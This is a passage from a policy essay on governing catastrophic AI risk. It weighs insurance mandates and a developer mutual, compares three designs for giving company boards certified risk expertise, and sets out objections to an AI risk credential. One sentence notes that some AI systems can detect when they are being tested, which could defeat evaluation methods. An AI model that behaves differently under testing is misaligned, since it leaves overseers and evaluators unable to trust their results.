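This is impressive evidence that outside experts can influence a board, but AI insurers would face a harder task. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout et al. write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, too fast for actuarial models to keep up. They recommend testing systems directly and using the results when setting prices. But someone still has to turn those results into a probability of catastrophe.

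*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurers must prevent more harm than they cause through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. They have sometimes failed to do this. Critics have found that some insurers underpriced policies to win customers, and that others encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

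Trout therefore rejects a broad mandate that would make many companies buy shallow cover. He prefers one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophes ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because they would then be judging their own risk again. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which did not fund this research.

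*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests a mutual, along with catastrophe bonds and government support. Trout is its lead author, so this isn't independent confirmation. People from OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of the report.

A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other. If five equal members shared a $10 billion loss caused by one of them, the other four would pay $8 billion. Developers also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would. But the insurance is supposed to correct these same companies' optimism, and if they all underestimate a danger, their mutual will too. The mutual might also be too small. Five members with $20 billion each could pay at most $100 billion, half of a $200 billion cap. The government could promise to cover the rest, but this would weaken the members' incentive to be careful.

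Trout also considers the objection that insurance could crowd out regulation. Legislators might think the problem solved once developers were insured, and insurers that profited from the mandate would lobby to keep it. In an earlier paper, Trout treats insurance as an addition to regulation and expects insurers to lobby for stricter safety rules, since these would reduce their losses. That is plausible for losses they expect to pay, but they have much less reason to care about catastrophic losses above the cap, and insurance can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim.

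### Three designs for a board

Directors approve strategies, budgets and major releases, and question the executives who propose them. They rarely build risk models, but they need to recognise when a safety claim lacks support and to hear from people who disagree with it.

A law could require every director to hold a credential, require one certified director, or leave the directors uncertified and require a certified officer to give them a signed opinion. The chance that a board notices a serious flaw in a safety plan depends on how its members think together as well as on what each knows. These invented figures are for a board of nine:

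| Board | Chance that at least one director notices the flaw |
|---|---|
| No one is certified, and each has an independent 20% chance | 87% |
| One certified director has a 60% chance, and the others rely on that person | 60% |
| All are certified with a 60% chance each, but they all miss the same flaws | 60% |
| All are certified and each has an independent 60% chance | Over 99.9% |

The 87% is too high, because uncertified directors share blind spots too. But the table shows how certification could make a board worse if it discouraged other directors from asking questions or gave them all the same assumptions.

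If every director had to be certified, nobody could leave the subject to a colleague. But this would exclude many people with other useful experience, such as former regulators or judges, unless the exam were easy enough to pass in a few weeks, and an exam that easy would prove little. The experience of banks is also discouraging, since those with more financial experts on their boards often lost more in the 2008 crisis. Directors who understand AI well may also be more excited by what it could achieve.

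Requiring one certified director is cheaper and resembles the American rule for large banks' risk committees. That director could explain technical reports and notice when management had left something out. But the company could choose someone agreeable, and the other directors could outvote that person. Equitable Life's non-executive directors depended so heavily on one actuary that they could not challenge him, and a board with a single AI expert could easily become just as dependent.

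A signed opinion from a certified officer puts the responsibility on someone who studies the risk. The officer could spend months examining the evidence, and a professional body could later check the work. The directors would still have to decide, but they would have a written warning or reassurance to consider. The nuclear case suggests that directors do not need to be experts to act on a clear warning from a credible source.

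This is the best of the three designs, provided the officer is well protected. Only the board should be able to dismiss the officer, and the board and the officer should each have to explain a dismissal to the regulator. The regulator should receive the officer's opinion at the same time as the directors, who should answer it in writing. An outside specialist should review the opinion, since an officer who works closely with a model's developers may come to share their confidence. A director who has managed dangerous technology could lead the questioning, whether or not they hold a certificate.

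Illinois already requires auditors to assess how a developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for its internal controls. This requirement could support this arrangement, because an auditor could report that a risk officer had a senior title but no access to the board.

Under this design, directors could still read a warning and approve the project, but they would do so knowingly and leave a record. If legislators want someone to be able to block a release, they would need to give that power to a regulator, because an officer whom the board can dismiss is unlikely to use it.

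### Objections to a credential

A credential could mislead investors, officials and the public into assuming that its holder has shown they can judge the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can show. California tries to prevent a similar misunderstanding by requiring auditors to describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence. It also dropped a proposal under which courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved organization had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An AI risk credential would need the same restraint, including a modest name such as "certificate in risk assessment methods". People often ignore disclaimers, so these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it.

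Developers could also capture the profession. They would supply many of its examiners, employ most of its members and pay its auditors. Competition between developers offers some protection, because each has a reason to expose a rule that favours a rival, but they all benefit from rules that are easy to satisfy. A levy would help, as would having the regulator assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. Neither would stop examiners from sincerely sharing the industry's views.

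Like-minded experts could form a closed circle even without influence from developers. AI safety researchers might exclude those who doubt that catastrophe is likely, or sceptics might exclude the researchers. The awarding body could reduce this risk by giving critics and people from other fields places on its exam board, as Florida does when it reviews hurricane models. It could also publish the questions and the marking. California's rule that an audit team must collectively have the necessary skills is a good precedent, because it leaves room for people who would never sit the exam.

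AI changes faster than syllabuses do. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold during a three-year course. The awarding body could examine candidates once on lasting methods and every year on current facts, and let certificates expire if holders fail to keep up. But some methods may become obsolete too, especially those for testing systems that can detect when they are being tested.

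There may also be too few suitable candidates. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise that the law requires, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If ten developers each needed two certified officers and ten outside auditors, the field would need only 120 people, but it would be hard to find that many with the technical knowledge and no recent ties to a developer. The profession could recruit engineers from nuclear power, aviation and computer security and teach them about AI, but this would take time. Until then, auditors may have to work in mixed teams.

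The most serious objection is that discipline could come too late. An actuary can lose a title after an insurer fails, and other insurers can learn from the case. After an irreversible AI catastrophe, punishing the person who signed the opinion would achieve almost nothing, and the disciplinary panel might not survive to do it. The profession would therefore have to discipline members for what they did before any loss, such as hiding a disagreement, ignoring a near miss or signing an opinion without access to the evidence. Random inspections could catch careless and dishonest members in time, but they could not catch a careful specialist whose judgment was wrong.
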